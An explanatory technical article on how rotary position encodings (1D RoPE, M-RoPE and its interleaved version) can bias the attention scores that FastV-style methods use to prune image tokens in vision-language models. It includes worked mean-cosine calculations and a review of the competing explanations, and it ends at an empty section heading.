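# Position bias in the attention scores used to prune image tokens in vision-language models

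## How attention scores are used to discard image tokens

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. It receives an image as a sequence of vectors called visual tokens, each of which represents one patch of the image and has a position in the model's input. A photograph can take up several hundred visual tokens, often far more than the question about it, and every layer of the model has to process them all. Since 2024, many methods have reduced this work by discarding most of the visual tokens, which is called token pruning. *SparseVILA* (2025), which presents one such method, distinguishes query-agnostic approaches, which choose tokens from the image alone, from query-aware approaches, which also use the text. A common query-aware score is the attention that a visual token receives from the text. Position bias is the part of this score that can depend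 on where the token is in the sequence rather than on what its patch shows.

### From image to sequence

Much of the research on pruning uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, takes an image of 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and the encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. A small two-layer network, the projector, then converts each vector to the width of the language model's word vectors. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the shapes as 576 × 1,024 before the projector and 576 × 5,120 after it, for the 13-billion-parameter version. The projector doesn't change the number or order of the vectors. They then enter the language model, Vicuna, which is a fine-tuned Llama 2 (*Comparison Visual Instruction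 Tuning*, 2024). The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers.

A language model takes a sequence as input, so the grid of patches has to be flattened. LLaVA-1.5 does this in raster order, row by row from top left to bottom right. If rows and columns are counted from zero, the patch in row *r* and column *c* is at position 24*r* + *c* among the visual tokens. The top row fills positions 0 to 23 and the bottom row 552 to 575. Patches that are side by side are one step apart in the sequence, while patches directly above and below each other are 24 steps apart. Later tokens come from lower in the image, so a preference for late tokens favors the bottom of the image over the top.

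The input begins with the system prompt, a fixed text with general instructions, followed by the 576 visual tokens and then the user's question. The last token of the input therefore comes after the whole image. The visual token nearest to it is the bottom-right patch, and the top-left patch is 575 positions further away. These distances can be larger in models that accept larger images. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, uses up to 2,880 visual tokens.

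### Attention and the causal mask

Each layer of the language model updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens. For this it computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key measures how well the two match. Dividing by the square root of the vectors' length *D* keeps the numbers in a workable range, and the softmax function then turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

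$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{D})}$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is how much token *i* attends to token *j*. The attention output for token *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer does this several times in parallel with different learned matrices, and each copy is called a head. Because the weights sum to one, one token can gain attention only if others lose it.

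The sum in the denominator stops at *i* because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Since the image comes before the question, the visual tokens' keys and values are the same whatever the user asks. Anything in the score that reflects the question has to come from the query side. The last prompt token is the only one that can attend to the entire prompt, and the model produces the first word of its answer from that position. That makes it the obvious choice for judging from a single token's attention which patches matter for the question.

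LLaVA-1.5 and most related models also use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position before taking their dot product. The attention weight between two tokens therefore depends on the distance between them as well as on their content.

### FastV

The best-known pruning method of this kind is FastV, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024). It needs no training and has two settings, the pruning layer *K* and the pruning ratio *R*. As people run it in practice, it works like this:

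1. Run the first *K* layers on the full sequence.
2. Take the attention weights from the last prompt token to each visual token and average them over the heads. This average is the last-token attention.
3. Rank the visual tokens by it.
4. Drop the lowest *R* per cent.
5. Run the remaining layers on the shorter sequence, in which the surviving tokens keep their original position numbers.

With *K* = 2 and *R* = 50 per cent, LLaVA-1.5 processes all 576 visual tokens in its first two layers and 288 in the other thirty.

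Step 2 differs slightly from the paper's description. Chen and colleagues write that they rank each token by the average attention it receives from all other tokens. A user of their code, feiyu12138 (2024), pointed out in *Average Attention or Attention on last token?* that the program uses only the last token's attention, and Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, also give the last text token as the criterion in practice. The difference matters for position bias because an average over all tokens would have its own bias, probably towards the top of the image. Under the causal mask, the first visual token can receive attention from the 575 visual tokens after it, while the last visual token can receive attention from none of them. Claims about FastV's bias concern the last-token version.

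Language models usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens (the KV cache) to avoid recomputing them. A model can prune image tokens during the first pass and store only the remaining tokens, so the whole answer depends on one ranking. Alternatively, it can store all the tokens and rank the image tokens again for each new word of the answer. The replies under feiyu12138's question describe both methods, with slightly different results expected from each. The first method saves memory as well as computation, but a patch it discards is unavailable for the rest of the answer, even if it would have been needed for a later sentence.

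FastV was motivated by the finding that image tokens receive little attention in deep layers. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer 1,000 image-text prompts from captioning, question answering and embodied reasoning tasks, and measured how much attention the output tokens gave to each part of the input. Visual tokens made up 64 per cent of the input on average. From the third layer on, however, the system prompt received 85 per cent of all attention, and each of its tokens received on average 472 times as much as a visual token. In the first two layers, a visual token received about half as much attention as a system-prompt token. Chen and colleagues suggested that the shallow layers gather the image's content into a few "anchor" tokens elsewhere in the prompt, after which the visual tokens themselves are largely unnecessary.

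The image as a whole receives little attention in deep layers, which is a reason to think that visual tokens can be dropped there. This low overall attention doesn't show which tokens to drop, so the ranking needs separate justification.

The method still became popular because of its results. At *K* = 2 and *R* = 50 per cent, Chen and colleagues reported that it cut computation by about 45 per cent, measured in FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations). The 7B model's average score over four benchmarks was 69.7 with pruning and 69.8 without, and the 13B model scored 73.6 with and without pruning. They also timed the 13B model on a single GPU, where the time per question fell from 0.539 to 0.341 seconds. However, the timing run used *K* = 0, where the method has no attention scores yet and drops tokens at random before the language model starts. It therefore measures the time saved by a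 shorter sequence but excludes the time needed to rank tokens.

These figures are from 2024 and newer methods have surpassed them, but the score is still in use. *VLM-Pruner* (2025) includes FastV among its baselines on Qwen2-VL-7B, a model outside the LLaVA family, and *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) tests FastV on LLaVA-1.5 with budgets as low as 32 visual tokens.

### PyramidDrop and SparseVLM

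*PyramidDrop* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also ranks visual tokens by how well their keys match the query of the last instruction token, but it prunes in stages and keeps a fixed share of the tokens at the end of each. With four stages and a share of one half, this reduces computation by about 53 per cent in theory.

*SparseVLM* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) scores visual tokens using a selected group of prompt tokens instead of the single last token. It first selects the prompt words that most closely resemble the image (in a question, these tend to be nouns rather than prepositions), then averages the attention from these "raters" to each visual token. It also sets how many tokens to drop at each layer and merges some of the discarded tokens into compact replacements.

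*Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares these three methods with three more recent ones. Four of the six rank image tokens by attention from the output position, which is in effect FastV's score, and the other two use attention from text tokens in at least some layers. A fault in text-to-image attention would therefore affect several methods besides FastV.

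### Why prune early, and what the ranking assumes

All else equal, the earlier a method prunes, the more it saves, because every layer after the cut runs on the shorter sequence. Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of one layer as

$$4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm$$

where *n* is the number of tokens, *d* the width of the model and *m* the inner width of the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. The middle term is the one that grows with the square of the sequence length, and papers on pruning like to stress it. For a 7B model with 576 visual tokens it comes to only about 3 per cent of the total. Cost is close to proportional to *n*, so for a model with *T* layers the saving on visual tokens is roughly

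$$R \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{T}\right)$$

For a 32-layer model that drops 75 per cent of its visual tokens, this product gives a saving of 68 per cent at *K* = 3 and 56 per cent at *K* = 8, matching the rounded values that Endo and colleagues report. At *K* = 16 the same pruning ratio would save under 38 per cent. A single pruning step must therefore come in the first few layers to give a large saving.

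Choosing tokens this way assumes that high attention means high importance. The assumption is partly justified, because the attention weight multiplies a token's value vector in the last token's update, so a visual token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing at that layer. But the ranking uses the weight at a single layer to predict which tokens will matter in thirty later layers. It also ignores what the value vector contains and compares tokens at very different distances from the last prompt token as if distance had no effect.

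How well the assumption holds seems to depend on the layer. Xing and colleagues dropped visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B at layers 2, 8, 16 and 24, ranking them by attention from the text, and measured accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images. At layer 16, the model could lose 90 per cent of its visual tokens without an obvious decline in accuracy, but at layer 2 it was sensitive to any pruning ratio. The attention maps were nearly uniform over the image in shallow layers and concentrated on the parts relevant to the question in the middle layers. Xing and colleagues concluded that the shallow layers need all the visual tokens. Endo and colleagues think the early scores lead to the wrong tokens being kept, and that pruning early with a better score could do much less damage.

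An ablation in the FastV paper casts some doubt on the assumption that early attention scores reflect relevance. With *K* = 2 and *R* = 50 per cent, Chen and colleagues compared their ranking with a random choice of tokens. On Flickr30k, a captioning benchmark, the ranking scored 70.0 and the random choice 68.3. On A-OKVQA, which tests questions that need general knowledge, the scores were 78.4 and 78.2. Either almost any half of the visual tokens is enough for these tasks, or the early score carries little information about relevance, and quite possibly both are true. A ranking keeps only the order of the scores, so where attention is nearly uniform and differences in patch content barely affect it, even a weak systematic effect of position can determine which tokens are kept.

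### The finding and its usual explanation

Endo and colleagues found that the tokens that survive early pruning by last-token attention cluster at the bottom of the image. They attributed this to rotary position encoding (RoPE), which is now the usual explanation. Under RoPE, attention tends to weaken with distance, and in raster order the top of the image is furthest from the last prompt token. Zhao and colleagues report a similar bias in LLaVA-1.5 but attribute it mainly to a bias toward recent tokens that language models learn in training, which changes to the position encoding could not fully remove. The clustering is therefore better supported than the rotary explanation. The evidence for both also comes from a narrow group of models. Endo and colleagues ran their main experiments on a LLaVA-style model built on Llama 2 7B, and LLaVA-1.5 uses a descendant of Llama 2. Newer model families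 number their visual tokens differently and use other rotary settings, so it is unclear whether the clustering and the rotary explanation both hold for them.

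## What one-dimensional rotary encoding predicts

The rotary explanation depends on a property that *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) claimed for RoPE when introducing it. Under this property, called "long-term decay", the match between a query and a key should weaken as the two tokens move apart. LLaVA-1.5 uses 1D RoPE, which gives every token, image or text, one running position number, so the distance between two tokens is their separation in the flattened sequence. (Qwen2-VL and its successors number image tokens by row and column, which requires a different calculation.) Under 1D RoPE, one can calculate how large the effect would be for an image of 576 tokens, and what must be true of the queries and keys for it to appear at all.

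### The logit under RoPE

The scaled dot product that goes into the softmax is called the logit. Suppose the query belongs to a token at position *m* and the key to a token at position *n*, and that each has $d_h$ entries. RoPE groups these entries into $d_h/2$ pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then turns the point in plane *j* by an angle proportional to the token's position, $m\theta_j$ for the query and $n\theta_j$ for the key. The rotation speeds form a geometric series:

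$$\theta_j = b^{-2j/d_h}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, d_h/2 - 1$$

The constant *b* is the rotary base. With the usual value of 10,000, the fastest plane turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian.

The algebra is easiest with complex numbers. If $q_j$ and $k_j$ are the query and key in plane *j* before rotation, then RoPE multiplies them by $e^{im\theta_j}$ and $e^{in\theta_j}$. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the real part of one times the complex conjugate of the other, so the contribution of plane *j* is

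$$\mathrm{Re}\left(q_j e^{im\theta_j}\,\overline{k_j e^{in\theta_j}}\right) = \mathrm{Re}\left(q_j \overline{k_j}\, e^{i(m-n)\theta_j}\right) = |q_j||k_j|\cos\big((m-n)\theta_j + \varphi_j\big)$$

where $\varphi_j$ is the angle between the query and the key before rotation. Adding up the planes and scaling gives the logit:

$$z_{m,n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{j=0}^{d_h/2-1} |q_j||k_j| \cos\big((m-n)\theta_j + \varphi_j\big)$$

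The positions matter only through their difference, *m* − *n*. A longer system prompt before the image therefore does not change the rotation between the question and a patch, but a longer question does, because it moves the last prompt token further from the image.

Content determines the lengths $|q_j|$ and $|k_j|$ and the angles $\varphi_j$, and position adds the extra rotation. Two visual tokens with identical keys, such as two patches of the same blue sky, can therefore receive different logits from the same query. *LLM Biases* (2026) makes this comparison for general sequences and notes that the favored position depends on the lengths and angles in each plane as well as on distance. So RoPE can produce position bias, but the formula alone doesn't determine which positions it favors.

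### The mean-cosine curve

To get a definite prediction, one has to assume something about the queries and keys. Cho, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference*, take the simplest route. They leave the queries and keys out, keep the rotations, and average the cosines at a distance Δ:

$$\mathcal{D}(\Delta) = \frac{2}{d_h}\sum_{j=0}^{d_h/2-1} \cos(\Delta\,\theta_j)$$

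This is the mean-cosine curve. It equals 1 at distance zero and falls, with oscillations, as distance grows. The curve leaves out the queries and keys, which amounts to assuming that the query and key point in the same direction within each plane (all $\varphi_j = 0$) and that every plane has equal weight. Under those assumptions, the logit at distance $\Delta$ equals $\mathcal{D}(\Delta)$ times the logit at distance zero.

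Take a head with 128 dimensions, as in Vicuna-7B, and a last prompt token that comes 50 places after the final visual token. The first visual token is then 625 places away. The sum over the 64 planes gives these values:

| Visual tokens | Distance | Base 10,000 | Base 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token (bottom right) | 50 | 0.546 | 0.675 |
| First token (top left) | 625 | 0.105 | 0.517 |
| Bottom row, average | 50–73 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
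| Top row, average | 602–625 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

The row averages show the trend more reliably than the values at single distances, where oscillations can move the curve far from it. For example, distance 625 falls in a trough for base 10,000.

The curve falls because fewer planes have cosines near 1 as the distance grows. A plane's cosine is close to 1 when the plane has turned by much less than a radian. Planes that have turned many times have cosines scattered between −1 and 1, which largely cancel. With base 10,000, 36 of the 64 planes have turned by less than a radian at distance 50, but only 19 at distance 625. With base 1,000,000, the counts are 45 and 34.

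Replacing the sum by an integral gives the trend without the oscillations:

$$\mathcal{D}(\Delta) \approx 1 - \frac{\ln \Delta + 0.577}{\ln b}$$

This formula holds for distances of more than a few tokens that are still well below the base (0.577 is Euler's constant). For the example, it gives 0.51 and 0.24 with base 10,000, and 0.68 and 0.49 with base 1,000,000. The drop between two distances is the natural logarithm of their ratio, divided by ln *b*.

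The predicted bias depends heavily on the length of the question. After a 50-token question, the trend drops by 0.27 from the last visual token to the first. If 500 tokens of text follow the image, the distances run from 500 to 1,075 and the drop is only 0.08. With the 2,880 visual tokens of LLaVA-NeXT and a 50-token question, the drop is 0.44. The bias should therefore be strongest with many image tokens and short questions, which is unfortunately also when pruning is most attractive.

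The drop is also uneven. In the 576-token example, about three quarters of it occurs in the lower half of the image. If the curve described the scores well, the preference for lower patches would be strong near the bottom edge and weak among the top rows.

How much a given drop affects attention depends on the size of the logits, because the softmax exponentiates them. Suppose a fully aligned query and key would have a logit of 4 at distance zero. With base 10,000, the difference of 0.26 between the row averages becomes a logit difference of about 1, so a bottom-row token receives roughly 2.8 times the attention of an equally relevant top-row token. With base 1,000,000, the factor is about 1.75. If the aligned logit were 1, the factors would be only 1.3 and 1.15, but even a factor of 1.15 could decide the ranking among similar patches.

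### The role of the rotary base

Cho and colleagues use a base of 10,000 in their analysis, as do most descriptions of RoPE in LLaVA-type models. A larger base weakens the predicted bias but doesn't remove it. Under the trend formula, raising the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the drop across the image by a third, from 0.27 to 0.18, and Llama 3's base of 500,000 gives a drop of 0.19.

Developers raised the base to make models work on longer texts. The usual justification, which the curve also suggests, is that a larger base slows the decay of attention. *LongReD* (2025), for instance, argues this and supports it with calculations on Llama-3-8B in which a theoretical upper bound rises as the base goes from 500,000 to 5 × 10¹³, but an upper bound doesn't measure where the model attends.

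Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues dispute the usual justification in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024). They think models match content mainly in the slow planes, and that a larger base helps by keeping those planes from drifting out of alignment over a long text. They also trained versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, from scratch with bases of 10,000 and 500,000 and a context of 8,000 tokens. On held-out text from a Wikipedia dataset, perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better, was 4.463 with the smaller base and 4.449 with the larger one. On FlanV2, an instruction dataset, it was 6.443 with the smaller base and 6.459 with the larger one. The base therefore made almost no difference to how well the model predicted text at this context length, which is more than enough for an image and a question.

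A comparison of two models gives another reason not to infer a model's bias from its base. Barbero and colleagues examined which planes have large queries and keys in Gemma 7B and in Llama 3.1 8B, whose base is 50 times larger. In both models, the large values began at roughly the same rotation speed, in planes that turn by at most a few ten-thousandths of a radian per token. Training seems to have selected planes by their rotation speed rather than by their position in the series. If this holds for other models, the mean-cosine curve exaggerates the difference between models with different bases, because it weights all planes equally even though the models use them very unequally.

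### Whether attention has to decay

Papers on pruning often treat the decay as a property of the RoPE formula. *ASAP* (Pathak and Han, 2026), which presents a pruning method for LLaVA models, says that RoPE's way of computing the score "inherently imposes a distance decay penalty". *MCA-LLaVA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which renumbers image tokens to reduce hallucinations, goes further and attributes the preference for late tokens to the model's internal mechanisms "rather than an attention pattern learned based on training". Both papers report attention concentrated low in the image, which fits the claim, but a learned preference for recent tokens would produce the same pattern.

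The claim goes back to a derivation by Su and colleagues that establishes much less. Write $h_j = q_j\overline{k_j}$ for the content part of plane *j*, with $h_{d_h/2} = 0$, and $S_j$ for the sum of the first *j* rotation factors $e^{i\Delta\theta}$. Summation by parts then gives

$$\left|\sum_j h_j e^{i\Delta\theta_j}\right| \le \max_j |h_{j+1}-h_j| \; \sum_j |S_{j+1}|$$

The last sum tends to shrink as distance grows, as Su and colleagues showed by plotting its average out to a distance of about 250. This lowers an upper bound on the logit's magnitude, but the logit itself can still rise or fall within that bound. A negative logit that moves closer to zero increases attention.

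The upper bound can also be much too high to constrain the dot product. In the simplest case, $h_j = 1$ in all 64 planes. Before scaling, the dot product at distance zero is 64, its maximum, while the bound is 2,080. At distance 625, with base 10,000, the bound is still above 370, more than five times that maximum. The mean-cosine curve shows that the dot product does decay in this case, but the decay follows from the assumption that query and key point the same way in every plane, not from the bound.

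Without that assumption the decay is no longer guaranteed. If a query and key point in opposite directions in every plane, each $\varphi_j$ is half a turn and the curve turns upside down, so that attention tends to increase with distance. Barbero and colleagues prove something more general: for any query and any chosen distance *r*, some key gives the largest logit at exactly that distance. The construction is short. Take the query and rotate it as RoPE would over *r* positions, then use the result as the key. The dot product becomes

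$$\sum_j |q_j|^2 \cos\big((\Delta - r)\theta_j\big)$$

All the cosines equal 1 only when Δ = *r*. With the same rotation speeds, a head that learned this arrangement with *r* = 625 would attend most to the top-left corner of the image in the worked example.

If the entries of the query and key are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected logit is zero at every distance. Rotating such a key doesn't change its distribution, so distance has no systematic effect on the logit. Barbero and colleagues illustrated this with synthetic sequences. The logits fell with distance when they set every query and key to a vector of ones, but not when they drew each one at random. They also saw no clear decay when they drew a single random query and a single random key and repeated them along the whole sequence. Repeating the same query and key at every position is therefore not enough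 to produce decay, because the two must also be aligned with each other.

### The curve as a measure of content matching

A more defensible reading of the mean-cosine curve doesn't require every query and key to be aligned. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) compares two keys at the same distance from the query, one a noisy copy of the query and the other random. The similar key's lead in expected logit is proportional to the same sum of cosines. This lead shrinks as distance grows, and with a very small base it can turn negative, so that the random key scores higher. *CoPE* (2026) calls this the decay of semantic attention and attributes it mainly to the slow planes. That explanation makes sense for very long texts, but across a 576-token image at base 10,000, the planes that go out of alignment are mostly in the middle of the frequency range.

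This reading leads to a different prediction for pruning from the usual one. An irrelevant patch has an expected logit of zero wherever it is, so being at the top of the image doesn't lower its expected logit. A relevant patch's lead over irrelevant patches, however, would be less than half as large in the top row as in the bottom row (0.22 against 0.48). Pruning would therefore favor late tokens among the patches that match the question, with no clustering among the rest. If a model instead keeps a block of bottom-row patches regardless of what they show, loss of content matching can't be the whole explanation, and some part of the query must be aligned with visual keys in general.

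### Trained queries and keys

Real queries and keys are neither fully aligned nor random. *TriAttention* (2026), which presents a method for compressing the KV cache, starts from the fact that they can cluster tightly around a fixed center in each head. Where they do, one can replace them by the two centers, and the logit becomes a function of distance alone:

$$z(\Delta) \approx \sum_j \big[a_j \cos(\theta_j\Delta) + b_j \sin(\theta_j\Delta)\big]$$

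The centers determine the coefficients $a_j$ and $b_j$. The mean-cosine curve is the special case in which all the $a_j$ are equal and all the $b_j$ are zero. In trained heads the coefficients vary, and the curves differ from head to head. Some peak at short distances and others at long distances, where they produce attention sinks (tokens with little content that still draw large attention). These curves support the rotary explanation better than the bound does, because they show that a head with clustered queries and keys has a distance preference that is largely independent of content.

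The equal weighting of planes is unrealistic too. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that queries and keys in RoPE models, including Llama-2-7B, a close relative of LLaVA-1.5's language model, have a few dimensions with very large values, defined as more than five times the head's average. These values occur in similar dimensions across heads and appear from the first layers on. GPT-2 and OPT, which don't use RoPE, lack them. The large values also affect how the model uses its input. When Jin and colleagues replaced the largest values in Llama 3 8B with averages while it read the prompt, its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 76.9 to 4.0 per cent. Replacing small values instead left it at 77.4 per cent.

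A few planes therefore dominate the logit, and the decay across an image depends on how fast those planes turn. Barbero and colleagues found that in every layer of Gemma 7B, the queries and keys are largest in the slow planes. A plane that turns by 0.0003 radians per token turns by less than 0.2 radians over 625 tokens, which lowers the cosine by under 2 per cent if the query and key start aligned. If the scores that FastV ranks came mostly from such planes, RoPE would favor the bottom of the image only slightly.

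The early layers, where FastV prunes, may be an exception. Gemma 7B used the fast planes more in its first and last layers than in the layers between. In some of the heads that used them, a token attended almost entirely to itself or to the token just before it, regardless of meaning. The last prompt token and the one before it are both text, so such heads probably contribute little to the ranking of patches. Heads that use the middle planes could contribute more. However, Barbero and colleagues made these measurements on quotations from Shakespeare, and image patches may well produce keys with different directions and sizes.

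Last-token attention averages over all the heads in a layer, so the score's position bias depends on how the heads' curves, which have different shapes, combine. The formula does not guarantee that they cancel or that they add up to a preference for the bottom of the image.

Cho and colleagues changed the position numbers of visual tokens while keeping the tokens the same. They reduced the image in LLaVA-1.5 from 576 to 64 visual tokens, using a method that ignores the question, and measured how much attention the remaining tokens received on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. These tokens received a smaller total share of attention when they kept their original position numbers than when they were renumbered consecutively, which brings the early ones closer to the text. This is good evidence that distance reduces attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5, on average over heads. However,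 the experiment measured the image's share of attention relative to the text's, while pruning scores use the order of patches within the image. Renumbering also changes the distances between the visual tokens themselves.

All of this depends on the angles $\varphi_j$, which come from the query and key matrices that a model learns in training. This undermines the contrast in *MCA-LLaVA* between a built-in bias and a learned one. It also narrows the disagreement that Endo and colleagues have with Zhao, Yuan and colleagues over whether RoPE or training causes the clustering. A language model that has learned from text to prefer nearby words can store that preference in these angles, and RoPE then applies it to image patches as well. RoPE permits distance decay but doesn't force it, so whether the early layers favor the bottom of the image has to be tested in each model, even when models share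 the same encoding and base.

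## What multimodal rotary encoding and other position schemes predict

Raster order places vertical neighbors in the image far apart in the sequence. Many newer models number their visual tokens differently, and some schemes aim specifically to remove this distortion. One can also compute the mean-cosine curve for these schemes, under the same idealized assumptions as for 1D RoPE. For most of them, the curve predicts a much weaker preference for the bottom of the image than it does for 1D RoPE, and for some it predicts a preference for the center or even the top.

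### Three position numbers for each token

The best-known alternative is multimodal RoPE (M-RoPE), which the Qwen team at Alibaba introduced with *Qwen2-VL* (2024). It gives every token three position indices, for time, height and width. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how these are assigned. A text token has the same index on all three axes, so for text alone M-RoPE is equivalent to 1D RoPE. The visual tokens of one image share a single time index, and their height and width indices follow the row and column of the patch. In a video, the time index increases from frame to frame.

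*RIG-RoPE* (2026), a later proposal for multimodal position encoding, points out that text following an image starts after the largest index the image has used. Suppose 35 text tokens, with indices 0 to 34, come before a 24 × 24 image. Every patch then has time index 35, the height index runs from 35 in the top row to 58 in the bottom row, and the width index runs from 35 on the left to 58 on the right. The question starts at 59, whereas under 1D RoPE it would start at 611. The image therefore uses 24 position numbers instead of 576, and all of it is fairly close to the question, though the bottom-right patch is still the closest.

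Each rotary plane uses only one of the three indices. *GIRAFFE* (2024), a study of long-context vision-language models, gives the split as 2:3:3 for time, height and width, or 16, 24 and 24 planes in a head with 64. In the original version each axis has a consecutive block of planes, so the axes rotate at very different speeds. *HoPE* (2025), which proposes a different allocation, describes the original as giving time the fastest planes, an axis labeled *x* the middle ones and *y* the slowest. The calculations below follow the order in *GIRAFFE*, where height has the middle block. If *x* in *HoPE* means the horizontal axis, the two papers disagree, and under *HoPE*'s order the vertical effects calculated for this version would be horizontal.

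### The curve for each axis

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Where and How to Prune*, derived the attention score under M-RoPE for their study of agents that operate apps and websites from screenshots. The algebra is the same as in one dimension, except that the choice of index changes from plane to plane. If *a*(*j*) is the axis that plane *j* belongs to, and $\Delta_t$, $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_w$ are the distances along the three axes, the logit is

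$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{j=0}^{d_h/2-1} |q_j||k_j| \cos\big(\Delta_{a(j)}\,\theta_j + \varphi_j\big)$$

Cho and colleagues generalize the mean-cosine curve in the same way. They average the cosines within each axis and then weight each average by the axis's share of the planes:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{M-RoPE}} = w_t\,C_t(\Delta_t) + w_h\,C_h(\Delta_h) + w_w\,C_w(\Delta_w), \qquad C_g(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{a(j)=g} \cos(\Delta\,\theta_j)$$

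Here $n_g$ is the number of planes assigned to axis *g*, and $C_g$ is the average of their cosines. With a split of 16, 24 and 24, the weights $w_g$ are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Between two text tokens all three distances are equal, so the formula reduces to the 1D curve.

*Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), which proposes its own encoding, describes long-term decay as acting on each axis independently. That is true only under the conditions that produce decay in one dimension. On the time axis, all patches of an image are the same distance from the last prompt token, so the time planes rotate all the patches' keys by the same amount relative to that token's query. The time planes, which are a quarter of the total, therefore can't add position bias within a single image, whatever the queries and keys are.

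### The 24 × 24 example again

For a direct comparison with 1D RoPE, the last prompt token again comes 50 places after the image, which now means 50 after the image's largest index. The time distance is 73 for every patch. The height distance ranges from 50 in the bottom row to 73 in the top row, and the width distance from 50 at the right edge to 73 at the left.

With a base of 1,000,000, the M-RoPE curve falls by 0.04, from 0.686 at the bottom-right patch to 0.644 at the top-left patch. For 1D RoPE with the same base, the trend formula gives a drop of 0.18. Nearly all of the M-RoPE drop is vertical. From right to left, the curve changes by only about two millionths, because even the fastest width plane has turned by 0.013 radians at distance 73. The fastest height plane turns by 1.6 radians at the bottom row and 2.3 at the top, where a cosine falls steeply.

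If a fully aligned query and key would have a logit of 4 at distance zero, a bottom-row patch would receive about 1.18 times the attention of an equally relevant top-row patch. For 1D RoPE, the drop of 0.18 from the last patch to the first gives a factor of about 2.1. A factor of 1.18 can still determine which of two similar patches is kept, but a modest difference in content would outweigh it.

The five fastest height planes account for more than four fifths of the drop, so this result depends even more than the one-dimensional one on the assumption that all planes count equally. A head that relied on those five planes alone would have a strong vertical bias, since their average cosine falls from 0.45 at the bottom row to 0.01 at the top. A head that relied on the slow planes, where Barbero and colleagues found the largest queries and keys in Gemma 7B, would have almost no vertical bias.

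A smaller base weakens the predicted vertical bias under multimodal rotary encoding, although it strengthens the predicted bias under 1D RoPE. Li and colleagues write the rotation speeds of the Qwen models with a base of 10,000, and the drop from the bottom row to the top row is then only 0.01. With this base, the five fastest height planes turn by roughly 3 to 5 radians at the bottom row and 4 to 7 radians at the top row. Their cosines are higher at the top row, which offsets most of the fall in the cosines of the slower planes. With either base, the predicted vertical bias is well below that of 1D RoPE.

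### Longer questions and larger screenshots

More text after the image weakens the effect, as it does in one dimension. With 500 text tokens after the image instead of 50, and a base of 1,000,000, the vertical drop is below 0.01.

Under M-RoPE, larger images strengthen the predicted bias only slowly, because the distance range grows with the number of rows, not the number of patches. For example, a wide screenshot might fill 40 rows and 70 columns, or 2,800 visual tokens. Its largest index comes from the columns, so the text resumes 70 places after the image's starting index. The last prompt token, 50 places after the largest index, is then 80 to 119 away from the rows and 50 to 119 away from the columns. The curve falls by 0.05 from the bottom row to the top row, and still by almost nothing from right to left. Under 1D RoPE, the distances for the same screenshot would run from 50 to 2,849,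 and the trend formula gives a drop of 0.29. If M-RoPE models showed strong clustering at the bottom of large screenshots, this kind of distance decay would not explain it well.

### The interleaved version

Qwen3-VL keeps the three indices but changes which planes they use, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives long video as the reason. When each axis has its own block of planes, it covers only part of the range of rotation speeds, and studies had since linked this imbalance to worse results on long videos. Time, for example, gets only fast planes in that layout. With a base of 1,000,000, even the slowest of them makes half a turn in about 80 steps, and beyond that distance the time planes mostly produce oscillation.

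*Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) describes interleaved M-RoPE as assigning planes to the three axes one at a time, in a repeating cycle. Each axis therefore has fast, middle and slow planes. Text tokens still have three identical indices, so for them interleaved M-RoPE is the same as ordinary RoPE.

With 64 planes, a strict cycle gives time 22 planes and height and width 21 each. Since each axis now samples the whole range of speeds, the trend formula from one dimension applies to it, scaled by the axis's share of the planes:

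$$\text{drop along axis } g \approx w_g\,\frac{\ln(\Delta_{\text{far}}/\Delta_{\text{near}})}{\ln b}$$

In the 24 × 24 example with a base of 1,000,000, the drop is 0.009 both from bottom to top and from right to left. Interleaving thus removes most of the vertical preference and adds a slight horizontal one. For the wide screenshot, the horizontal drop (0.02) is larger than the vertical drop (0.01) because the columns cover a wider range of distances.

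These trends are smaller than the oscillations around them. An axis with 21 widely spaced planes has only a few fast ones, and their cosines don't cancel well. In the 24 × 24 example, the exact curve falls by 0.018 between the bottom and top rows but rises by 0.022 between the right and left edges, against the trend. Interleaved M-RoPE therefore doesn't firmly predict which side of an image a pruning method would favor, only that any preference from this source should be weak. The prediction for video is a little clearer. The time axis now has slow planes too, so later frames should have a mild advantage over earlier ones.

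### Whether position numbers can be neutral

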